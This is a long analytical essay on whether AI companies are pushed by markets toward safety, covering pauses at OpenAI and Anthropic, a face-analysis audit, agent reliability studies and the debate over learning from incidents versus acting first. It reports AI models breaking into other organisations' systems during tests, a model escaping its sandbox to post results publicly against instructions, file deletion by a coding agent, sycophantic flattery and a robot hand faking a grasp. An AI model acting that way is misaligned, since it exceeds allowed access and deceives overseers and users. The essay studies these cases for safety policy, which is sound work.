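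Investors seem to both discourage and encourage caution. Liu (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that OpenAI's August pause came as shareholders were complaining about slow growth. OpenAI's revenue had risen 18% in a quarter to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's had passed $11.5 billion. The new safeguards added to OpenAI's expenses, since it estimated that monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Yet Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day in November when it announced its delay. One morning's trading in a company that had been public for less than two weeks is very weak evidence that investors like caution, though it counts a little against the idea that they reliably punish it.

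Companies can have other reasons to wait. Some commenters quoted by Liu suspected that laboratories might learn to blame safety for training runs that had simply gone badly, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that in September it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because Astra was using so much of its capacity. A company that can't serve all its existing customers loses less than usual by waiting.

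### Whether a company that waits alone loses ground

Both companies maintain that caution puts them at a serious disadvantage unless other companies are cautious too. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, praise commercial competition for driving progress and giving people choice. But they also want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and to prove that safeguards are in place before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports their argument that cautious companies would otherwise fall behind. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI's September pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

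Amodei made the same point about Anthropic's delay, calling six weeks very substantial when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay uses up nearly half of a three-month lead. He also wrote that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, who has followed the company closely, agrees that it sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says that at other times it doesn't.

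Neither company has published figures that would let outsiders check how much it lost. Both benefit from claiming a loss, because a large sacrifice looks more admirable and makes a stronger case for binding rivals too. OpenAI's shortage of capacity in September suggests that its August pause did not drive customers away. But Altman said in August that the next model was still coming soon and that the pause would affect later ones, so any loss might take months to appear.

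Anthropic's choice of waiting period is more informative than either company's description of its sacrifices. Amodei wants a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a more capable one. Anthropic has adopted such a wait on its own, as an experiment, but for only 14 days. If Amodei thinks safety requires 60 days, Anthropic's wait is less than a quarter of what is needed. Competition may not explain the whole gap, since Anthropic called its version a first step and may still be working out how to use the time.

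Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) gives another sign of competitive pressure. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. It would be strange for a company to publish this about its own products unless its leaders felt unable to slow down enough alone. According to Siddiqui, Altman had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, but agreement looked difficult.

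Governments can reason as companies do. Axios quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that America can't pause because China won't. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answers that America has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. If he is right, shared rules among American companies would help even without an international agreement. If the lead is shorter than he thinks, the same problem would arise between countries.

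### Whether shared rules would protect the leaders

Critics suspect the companies' motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Amodei was proposing rules for a race his own company was winning, shortly before its public share sale. Amodei mentions in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of "regulatory capture", which means shaping rules to suit the companies they are meant to restrain.

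Rules can protect established companies because compliance has fixed costs. A $10 million audit is negligible for a company with revenue of $11.5 billion a quarter, but it could bankrupt a start-up that has raised $20 million. A limit on capability could also keep the current leaders ahead. But a limit that binds only the most capable models gives other developers time to catch up, and a law can exempt small developers, as California's SB 53 largely does.

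The proposals therefore need judging by their details, and OpenAI's post leaves out the important ones. Constantin notes that it does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without enforcement, a shared limit is another promise that each company can abandon when it believes its rivals have.

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator quoted by Axios, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. A company that wants to wait but fears losing ground should welcome a rule that makes its rivals wait too. Opposing such rules suggests that fear of rivals isn't its only reason for moving fast, though it might object to a particular bill because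 the drafting is poor or because 50 states could each demand a different audit.

### What happened after a public audit

Buyers could reward prevention more if they could compare products on it. An audit of face analysis software suggests what such comparisons might do. In the 2018 study Gender Shades, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess whether the person in a photograph is a man or a woman, using a set of faces balanced by sex and skin type. The programs made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the results to IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, and then published them with the companies' names.

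*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. All three companies in the first audit had released new versions within seven months.

| Company | In the first audit? | Error rate, May 2017 | Error rate, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | about 4.4% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9% | about 1.6% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | about 0.5% |
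| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% |

The three named companies' error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. In August 2018, Amazon's program still misclassified 31.4% of these women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%.

In 2018, the unnamed companies, Amazon and Kairos, made more errors than the named companies, and their overall error rates were in the same range as those of the named companies before the audit. People often cite these results as showing that the named companies improved more, but nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so either could have improved a great deal from a worse start.

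The comparison is also not randomised. Buolamwini and Gebru chose the companies they named partly for market share, and the follow-up added Kairos because it had publicly engaged with the first audit and Amazon because police were using its software. Five companies are too few to even out such differences. The named companies might have been about to improve anyway, and Kairos had seen the same publicity as everyone else. The largest gains were for the group that the audit had highlighted. This looks like a response to the audit, but error rates for lighter-skinned men were already so low that they had little room to fall.

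The speed of the response makes coincidence less likely. IBM released a new version in 66 days, and the other two companies took about 190. The companies were already competitors in May 2017, when the gap between Microsoft's best and worst groups was 20.8 percentage points, so competition alone had not closed the gap while customers had no figures to compare. By August 2018 it was 1.5 points. Naming several rivals at once probably also helped, because a company that did nothing would have looked worse than one that acted.

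If this explanation is right, publishing safety results that can be compared across companies would give those companies a competitive reason to prevent some faults. This would work only for faults that someone knows how to measure, and companies could tune their products to the published test. Raji and Buolamwini had an advantage here because neither the companies nor the public had received the test photographs.

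### Whether agents became more dependable as they improved

The reliability of AI agents is a good test of what customers can get through demand alone, because people tell pollsters that unreliability worries them and no law sets a standard for it. Rabanser and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. They ran each model five times on 165 general assistant tasks, such as finding information on the web and working with files, and on 26 airline customer service tasks. The different parts of reliability did not all change in the same way.

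Consistency remained low and improved little. Even the latest models often failed at tasks they had solved on another attempt, and smaller models were frequently as consistent as larger ones or more so. Gains in accuracy can lower consistency. Suppose an old model always solves half of its tasks and never solves the rest. Its accuracy is 50%, and its consistency score is a perfect 1. A new model still always solves the first half, and solves each of the others three times in five. Accuracy rises to 80%, but consistency falls to 0.52 because the user can't know which attempts at the harder tasks will work.

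Newer models were more predictable in that they were noticeably better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence came closer to their actual success rate. But a model that succeeds on 80% of tasks and claims 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated and still doesn't help the user decide which results to check. To provide that help, it must be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, which the researchers call discrimination. Recent models had generally improved at this in customer service but not on the general tasks, where some of the newest had become worse.

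In the customer service tests, the newest models broke rules such as the requirement to check a customer's identity much less often than earlier models did, and severe violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation.

So neither consistency nor the more useful half of predictability improved as fast as ability. The three companies' scores were also similar, which suggests that none had found it worthwhile, or possible, to win customers by being clearly more dependable. Rabanser and colleagues think developers may have deliberately trained for the parts that improved. If so, developers can respond to demand for dependability, at least when they have a measure to train against.

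Slow progress doesn't prove weak demand, because consistency may be hard to achieve. Customers may also need consistency less than they say. A programmer who reviews an assistant's code before using it can tolerate a tool that fails one time in ten, and Rabanser and colleagues credit this human check with the wide adoption of coding assistants despite their faults. As companies remove that check, the same failure rate will cost them much more, so demand for reliability should grow. Two sets of tasks are also a narrow basis for judging a market, especially since 26 customer service tasks are too few to show much about rare failures.

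### Which failures competition catches early

Competition gives developers good reason to prevent failures that happen often, that paying customers recognise and that buyers can find in a trial. If a customer service agent keeps failing to look up an order, a bank testing it will reject it within a week. The developer expects this, so it has good reason to find the fault first.

Competition tends to be slow to correct failures that appear after purchase. Codex's deletion of files was too rare to stand out in a short trial, but OpenAI responded quickly once users had reported their losses publicly. Flattery was noticed even later, because many customers liked it and it scored well on commercial measures for a while. In such cases, competition does more to speed up fixes after an incident than to encourage anyone to look for faults beforehand.

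Buyers have the least reason to push for prevention when the victims are not customers. The break-ins of 2026 made no product worse for the people paying for it. Pressure came instead from employees, governments and other laboratories, and most of it built up only after the first company disclosed an incident. Anthropic's six-week delay suggests that a company can go further than its customers ask, but Amodei doesn't expect voluntary restraint to be enough.

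## When to wait for incidents and when to act first

Developers can't look for every fault before a release, and many of the faults they could look for would never cause trouble, so they have to decide which to look for in advance and which to leave until they appear. People were arguing about this choice long before chatbots, mostly over chemicals, drugs and nuclear power.

### The case for learning by trial

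The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the best-known argument for waiting in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*. He distinguished anticipation, predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage, from resilience, the capacity to cope with dangers once they appear and to learn from them. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on the book, repeats his example from medicine. A rule that forbids a drug until its maker has proved it safe is anticipation, while an industry that can quickly develop drugs for new diseases provides resilience. Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but he thought resilience was usually better.

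His main reason was that anticipation requires people to know a lot. Wildavsky and Wildavsky, in *Risk and Safety*, explain that people need to know what the harm would be, how likely it is and which remedy would prevent it without making things worse. Resilience depends instead on general resources, such as money, knowledge and organisation, that people can use against any danger that arises. According to Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Wildavsky preferred anticipation only when people could predict a danger and knew what to do about it. The Air Canada chatbot's wrong answer met both conditions because the correct rule was on the airline's website, but few faults in a new language model are that easy to anticipate.

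Guarding against a failure that never comes also has a downside. Wildavsky held that richer societies are safer, so precautions that slow growth can lead to deaths. He and his co-author cite an estimate that a 15% rise in income reduces a 45-year-old factory worker's risks about as much as removing every hazard from the workplace. In a review of *Searching for Safety*, Katzman accepted the general pattern but doubted that it holds for each extra dollar, since people in Utah lived much longer than people in wealthier Nevada. A few million dollars of chatbot testing won't make a country measurably poorer, so the more relevant downside is that people may get a useful product late or never.

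In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan describe how the US government restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some, because it feared that criminals would hide their messages. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The danger was real, but a lasting restriction would have taken protection away from everyone else. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that restrictions based on expected harm need a stronger justification than those based on harm that has happened, particularly when a less restrictive remedy exists.

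Unnecessary precautions in AI are harder to identify. OpenAI initially withheld its GPT-2 language model in 2019 because it feared malicious uses, and it now considers that caution disproportionate to the model's apparent power. But when nothing bad happens after a precaution, it is often impossible to tell whether the danger was imaginary or the precaution worked.

OpenAI's current policy, iterative deployment, relies on reasoning similar to Wildavsky's. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explains that the company once expected artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work, to arrive in a single jump. In that case, the only way to practise for its arrival was to treat weak models as if they were dangerous. The company now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, so it can make each one safer by learning from how people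 use the one before. Releasing them in steps also gives society time to adapt.

OpenAI acknowledges some of the policy's limits. It says that lessons from one model are useful but not definitive for the next. If a model's risks became unacceptable, the company says it might test the model only in secure settings, restrict it to trusted users, or release tools the AI had built rather than the AI itself. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that OpenAI's post subtly favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, according to Fortune (2025). His objection matters most for failures that would give no such evidence until they happened.

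In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had made a broader case for learning from use in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would leave time to correct mistakes. They also show that tests can mislead. A sepsis prediction tool from Epic, a maker of health records software, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. The old records it learned from included that information, but for a new patient it would come too late to help.

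In their view, gradual adoption also screens out dangerous systems. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, but its owner would shut it down long before anyone let it run something important.

### When trial and error fails

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), AI safety researcher John Wentworth agrees that engineers in most fields succeed by trying designs and fixing what goes wrong. He argues that if this works for advanced AI, humanity will probably survive without much help from safety researchers. In his view, AI kills people mostly in worlds where this process breaks down, so researchers should concentrate on how that could happen.

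Waiting for incidents can fail when problems become hidden. Wentworth imagines an executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. They fix some bugs but also stop the software from reporting others, so customers still run into faults that the executive no longer sees. He thinks training on human ratings does much the same to AI, because it removes the faults that raters notice and favours those they overlook. In one experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to look as if it had grasped a ball by placing itself in front of it.

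Some of the evidence since then supports him. OpenAI's A/B test missed ChatGPT's flattery because users approved of the model, and training on dilemmas made Anthropic's model behave better in similar tests but not in a wider audit. But OpenAI's testers sensed that something was wrong, and Anthropic's audit detected what the other tests missed. A fault that training has hidden from one measure may still show up on another, if the developer has kept the second measure out of training and takes its results seriously.

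Developers may also not know what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, an AI designs a cheap fusion generator that people can build in a garage. It works, and nobody thinks to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. More trials would show only that it produces power. Asking the AI which questions to ask doesn't fully solve this, because people may be unable to check the answer. If one adviser told a medieval lord who had never seen gunpowder that the strange powder would explode, and another told him that it gave visions, he would have trouble judging who was right.

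Other harms take too long to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but no laboratory test could have shown what decades of large-scale use would do to people's brains.

Finally, developers may run out of attempts. Wentworth listed a sudden jump in AI's abilities as a familiar reason for iteration to fail. A commenter replied that the real problem is irreversible catastrophe, and Wentworth agreed. If each attempt at making a system safe has an independent 30% chance of success, a developer that can make five attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once, but a developer whose first failure is final has only a 30% chance. Slower progress allows more attempts, but the problem also changes as models become more capable, so lessons from the first four attempts may not help much with the fifth.

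Wentworth puts the probability that iteration alone will fail for human-level AI close to 1. His examples fall far short of establishing this, since they show only that iteration can fail in several ways. Another commenter objected that he treats iteration as either working or not, when research might improve it enough to make it work. Wentworth answered that such borderline cases are rare, because companies already fix the problems that customers and engineers notice, and a little more of the same work would seldom decide whether humanity survives.

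Even if he is right about survival, research on ordinary faults still has value. OpenAI was always likely to stop Codex from deleting files, but it mattered to users whether the company did so before or after they lost files.

### How the two sides answer each other

Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception by AI as an engineering problem. Developers can inspect a model's internals, use other AI to look for deception, and build defences outside the model, such as limits on what it can access and ways to reverse its actions. These defences would help even against a fault nobody had predicted, which is a good answer to Wentworth's point about not knowing what to look for, though a weaker one when the action can't be reversed.

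The break-ins of 2026 also count against Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that AI's risks would come mainly from deployment, after a system had proved itself in less important work. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models entered other organisations' systems during testing, before any cautious customer could have rejected them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, that doesn't mean AI will keep resembling earlier technologies.

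Resilience also has to be built before anyone can rely on it. For example, a hospital can use backups to recover from an AI-assisted cyberattack only if it made them beforehand. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that governments have done little to build resilience, partly because it requires many agencies, businesses and local bodies to work together.

A follower of Wildavsky should favour a limited release over both an indefinite ban and an immediate release to everyone. Wildavsky argued that a whole system stays safe because its parts take risks separately, and he recommended sampling the unknown "in small doses", as a car company does when it tries driverless cars on a few streets. Narayanan and Kapoor note that driverless cars took over two decades to develop because safety limited how much each round of trials could expand on the last. By contrast, OpenAI took two days to roll out the update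 that made ChatGPT flatter its users.

The parts must also be able to fail separately because, as Short points out, backups protect a system only if they don't fail together. He cites the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that serious accidents are normal in complex systems with closely linked parts. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, uses the same theory to argue that countries should prepare to absorb AI accidents. Both conclusions can be right. If thousands of businesses use the same model, they should prepare for its failures, but they can't rely on one another as backups.

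Short also objects that Wildavsky added up benefits and harms without asking who received them. Hugging Face gained nothing from the test in which OpenAI's models broke into its systems. Learning by trial and error also works only if companies want to learn, and Short found that their short-term interests had often led them away from learning.

The two sides agree more about irreversible harm than they appear to. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) already argued in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that people need to anticipate difficulties they could not recover from when the slightest error could spread into a catastrophe. Wentworth thinks advanced AI is such a case, while Narayanan and Kapoor consider it speculative. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a later reply to Wentworth, asks whether developers could move in careful steps from a fairly powerful AI under control to one that fully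 accepts correction. Even its author thinks that trying to build a superintelligence of that kind would be reckless and would probably fail.

Much of the dispute also concerns restrictions, but research need not restrict anything. Wildavsky objected to "trial without error", the demand that nobody try a technology until its safety is guaranteed. Researchers who provoke a fault in a copy that nobody depends on are learning by trial and error too, and nobody gets hurt if the copy is properly isolated. Their research also supplies the knowledge that people usually lack when they try to prevent harm in advance. Short similarly argued that in public health, scientists discovered many hazards by looking for them, and that these discoveries improved both prevention and the response to harm.

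### Five questions about a possible failure

Whether a developer can afford to wait for an incident depends mainly on five things.

Whether a developer can wait for an incident depends partly on whether the harm can be undone. Air Canada could repay a customer, but some losses are permanent even when the developer reacts quickly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal test in which a model was told to post its results only to the company's internal Slack. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted them publicly on GitHub. The post contained an idea for training small models faster. OpenAI soon closed it, but other people had seen it, and six later record-setting entries in a public competition built on the idea, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The idea was harmless, but OpenAI could not have recalled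 a dangerous one either.

A developer that waits for incidents must be able to find out about them. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes gaps in the duty to report. It also mentions two incidents, in May and June 2026, that became known only later. One was a breach of an Australian government health portal.

How much harm a fault does before it is fixed depends on how often it appears, how many people use the product and how long the repair takes.

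**Do small failures warn of large ones?** A coding agent that deletes an unimportant file may reveal a fault that would later cause it to delete a company's database. But there would be no such warning from a model that behaves well until it has enough power to do serious damage.

**Can the fix reach every copy?** A developer can replace a model on its own servers, but it can't make people who downloaded the model install a corrected version. Someone using the old version for an attack has good reason to keep it.

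The table gives approximate answers for four past cases and for a severe failure that nobody has yet seen.

| Case | Can the harm be undone? | Noticed? | Harm before a fix | Smaller warnings? | Can a fix reach every copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Mostly | Within hours | 16 hours of public tweets | None reported | Yes |
| Air Canada | Yes, with money | Only if a customer found the right rule | Unknown number of customers | Each error was small | Yes |
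| GPT-4o update | For most users | Within days | About five days of flattery | Yes, from the previous version | Yes, but the restored version had the same fault |
| 2026 break-ins | Partly | Up to seven months late | Several organisations' systems | Yes, in earlier tests | Yes |
| Severe failure not yet seen | Perhaps not | Perhaps too late | Unknown | Perhaps not | Not if people have downloaded the model |

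Waiting for an incident was most defensible with Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Its tweets were offensive, but everyone could see them and Microsoft could switch the bot off. Even so, having a few people read the tweets before publication would have taken little effort.

The harm in Air Canada's case was smaller and easier to repair, but waiting was harder to justify because the airline would hear only from customers who discovered the mistake, while the others would lose their money.

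ChatGPT had so many users that even a small share of vulnerable people justified a few days of testing the GPT-4o update before release. The typical user got a few days of excessive praise, which seems safe to fix after release, but some users were in mental health crises, and for them the harm might be permanent. OpenAI had already heard from people with strange beliefs about the previous version.

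The case for acting first is even stronger for the break-ins, because the victims had not agreed to take part, most of the known incidents at Anthropic went unnoticed for months, and earlier tests had shown milder forms of the same behaviour. The companies could have sealed and monitored the test environments even without knowing why a model might try to leave.

Most of what a developer would need to know about a severe failure is unknown in advance, and nobody can write a precise test for a fault they can't describe. But the developer can still prepare. Monitoring makes it more likely that someone will notice the failure, a limited release reduces the harm before a fix, and backups make some damage reversible. Keeping the weights private lets the developer withdraw the model.

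Restricting access to models can also stop defenders from using them to find weaknesses in their own systems, which is partly why Narayanan and Kapoor favour wide access. They also argue that open models follow the best private ones within months, so restricting access can delay misuse only briefly. Whether that delay is worthwhile depends on how much harm it prevents.

### What an earlier fix is worth

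Research on a possible fault pays if the harm it would avert before the market's own fix, multiplied by the chance that it finds the fault and the developer acts, exceeds its cost. In symbols, it pays if

*q* × *r* × *n* × *h* × *d* > *C*.

Here *r* is the chance of failure in one conversation, *n* is the number of conversations a day, *h* is the average harm per failure, and *d* is how many days sooner the fix comes because of the research. *C* is the cost of the research, and *q* is the chance that it finds the fault and the developer acts on the finding.

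Suppose a chatbot holds a billion conversations a day and has a fault that appears once in every 100,000. The fault causes 10,000 failures a day, so if users complain and the developer fixes it in four days, there are 40,000 failures in all. Research before the release would cost $500,000 and have a 50% chance of preventing them.

If each failure does $5 of harm, the total harm is $200,000 and the expected saving is half of that, $100,000, which is less than the research costs. If each failure does $100 of harm, the total is $4 million and the expected saving is $2 million, four times the cost of the research. The research breaks even at $25 of harm per failure.

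The time to a fix matters just as much. The next table keeps the chance of success at 50% and changes only how much sooner the research brings the fix.

| How much sooner | Expected saving at $5 per failure | Expected saving at $100 per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $25,000 | $500,000 |
| 4 days | $100,000 | $2 million |
| 30 days | $750,000 | $15 million |
| 180 days | $4.5 million | $90 million |

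At $5 per failure, the research is worth its cost if it brings the fix forward by more than 20 days. So a mild fault that nobody reports for six months can deserve more research than a costly one that the developer will fix tomorrow. Wentworth's point about companies fixing visible problems therefore matters even for everyday harm. If the company was going to fix a fault anyway, research prevents only the harm that would have occurred between the earlier fix and the later one.

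For the same reason, faster detection after release makes research before release less valuable. If better monitoring cut the time to a fix from four days to one, the research would barely pay for itself at $100 per failure. A developer might then do better to spend the money on monitoring, unless even the first day's harm would be too much.

The chance of success, *q*, is the chance that research finds the fault multiplied by the chance that the developer acts on the finding. Suppose these are 80% and five in eight, which gives the 50% in the example. At $50 of harm per failure, the expected saving over four days is $1 million, which is more than the research costs. If the developer acts only one time in four, *q* falls to 20% and the saving to $400,000, and the research is no longer worth its cost. OpenAI already had a poor test result for destructive actions when it released GPT-5.6. In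 such a case, a rule about which results block a launch may prevent more harm than another study.

The test should also count false alarms. If the research has a one in ten chance of causing a needless delay that costs users and the developer $20 million, the expected cost of delay is $2 million. This cancels the whole benefit at $100 per failure, even before counting the cost of the research. Wildavsky's worry about failures that never come is therefore a reason to make tests accurate and to check an alarm before delaying a release, but not to assume that looking for failures before release is wasteful.

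But a good test can be used on many releases. If the $500,000 test prevented $100,000 of expected harm from each of ten models, it would save $1 million and be worth its cost even at $5 per failure, provided that it was cheap to rerun. However, the company might write a similar test itself after the first incident, in which case only the savings on earlier releases should be credited to the research.

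All of these calculations include harm to everyone affected, so a developer that pays for only part of that harm would skip some research that is well worth doing.

### Where the test breaks down

For a common fault, a developer could at least roughly estimate each number in the example from past or simulated conversations. For a kind of failure that has never happened, nobody knows *r*, and perhaps not *h* either. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people can base a probability on similar past events, as car insurers do, or on a precise model, as poker players do. They argue that neither exists for catastrophic AI risk, so forecasters rely on personal judgement and their estimates differ by orders of magnitude.

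The same calculation can show how likely a disaster must be for the research to pay. If a disaster would do $10 billion of harm and the $500,000 project has a 1% chance of preventing it, the project pays when the disaster's probability is above one in 200. This threshold is helpful if all reasonable estimates fall on the same side of it. If they range from one in ten to one in 10,000, the calculation shows that people disagree about the disaster's probability but doesn't settle the disagreement.

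Research may still be worthwhile because it can reduce uncertainty about the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor compare catastrophic misalignment to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or not, and further measurements resolved the question. If AI risk is similar, research could justify strong precautions or show that they are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose many such precautions but want more funding for research on risks. The comparison isn't perfect, since astronomers knew exactly what to measure, which is less clear for AI risk.

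The test also doesn't account for whether a loss is reversible. It treats 40,000 losses of $100 as equal to a one in 1,000 chance of a $4 billion disaster, because both have an expected cost of $4 million. But most people can recover from losing $100, and the developer learns from their complaints. If the disaster destroyed the institutions that would have responded to it, there would be no later fix, so the test couldn't calculate how many days an earlier one would have saved.

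Putting a very large number on such a loss doesn't help much. If the harm is effectively infinite, any precaution that might prevent it is justified, whatever its downsides, even when two precautions work against each other. For example, an infinite harm would justify both publishing a model's weights, which might help defenders prepare for a catastrophe, and withholding them, which might keep the model from whoever would cause one.

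Whether to release now or wait depends partly on which decision the developer can reverse. A developer can still publish a model's weights after withholding them for three months, but it can't take them back once they're published. This favours delaying release when the possible harm is permanent and the delay will produce evidence. It doesn't favour delaying indefinitely, because delay can also cause permanent losses, such as when a patient dies before a useful medical tool becomes available.
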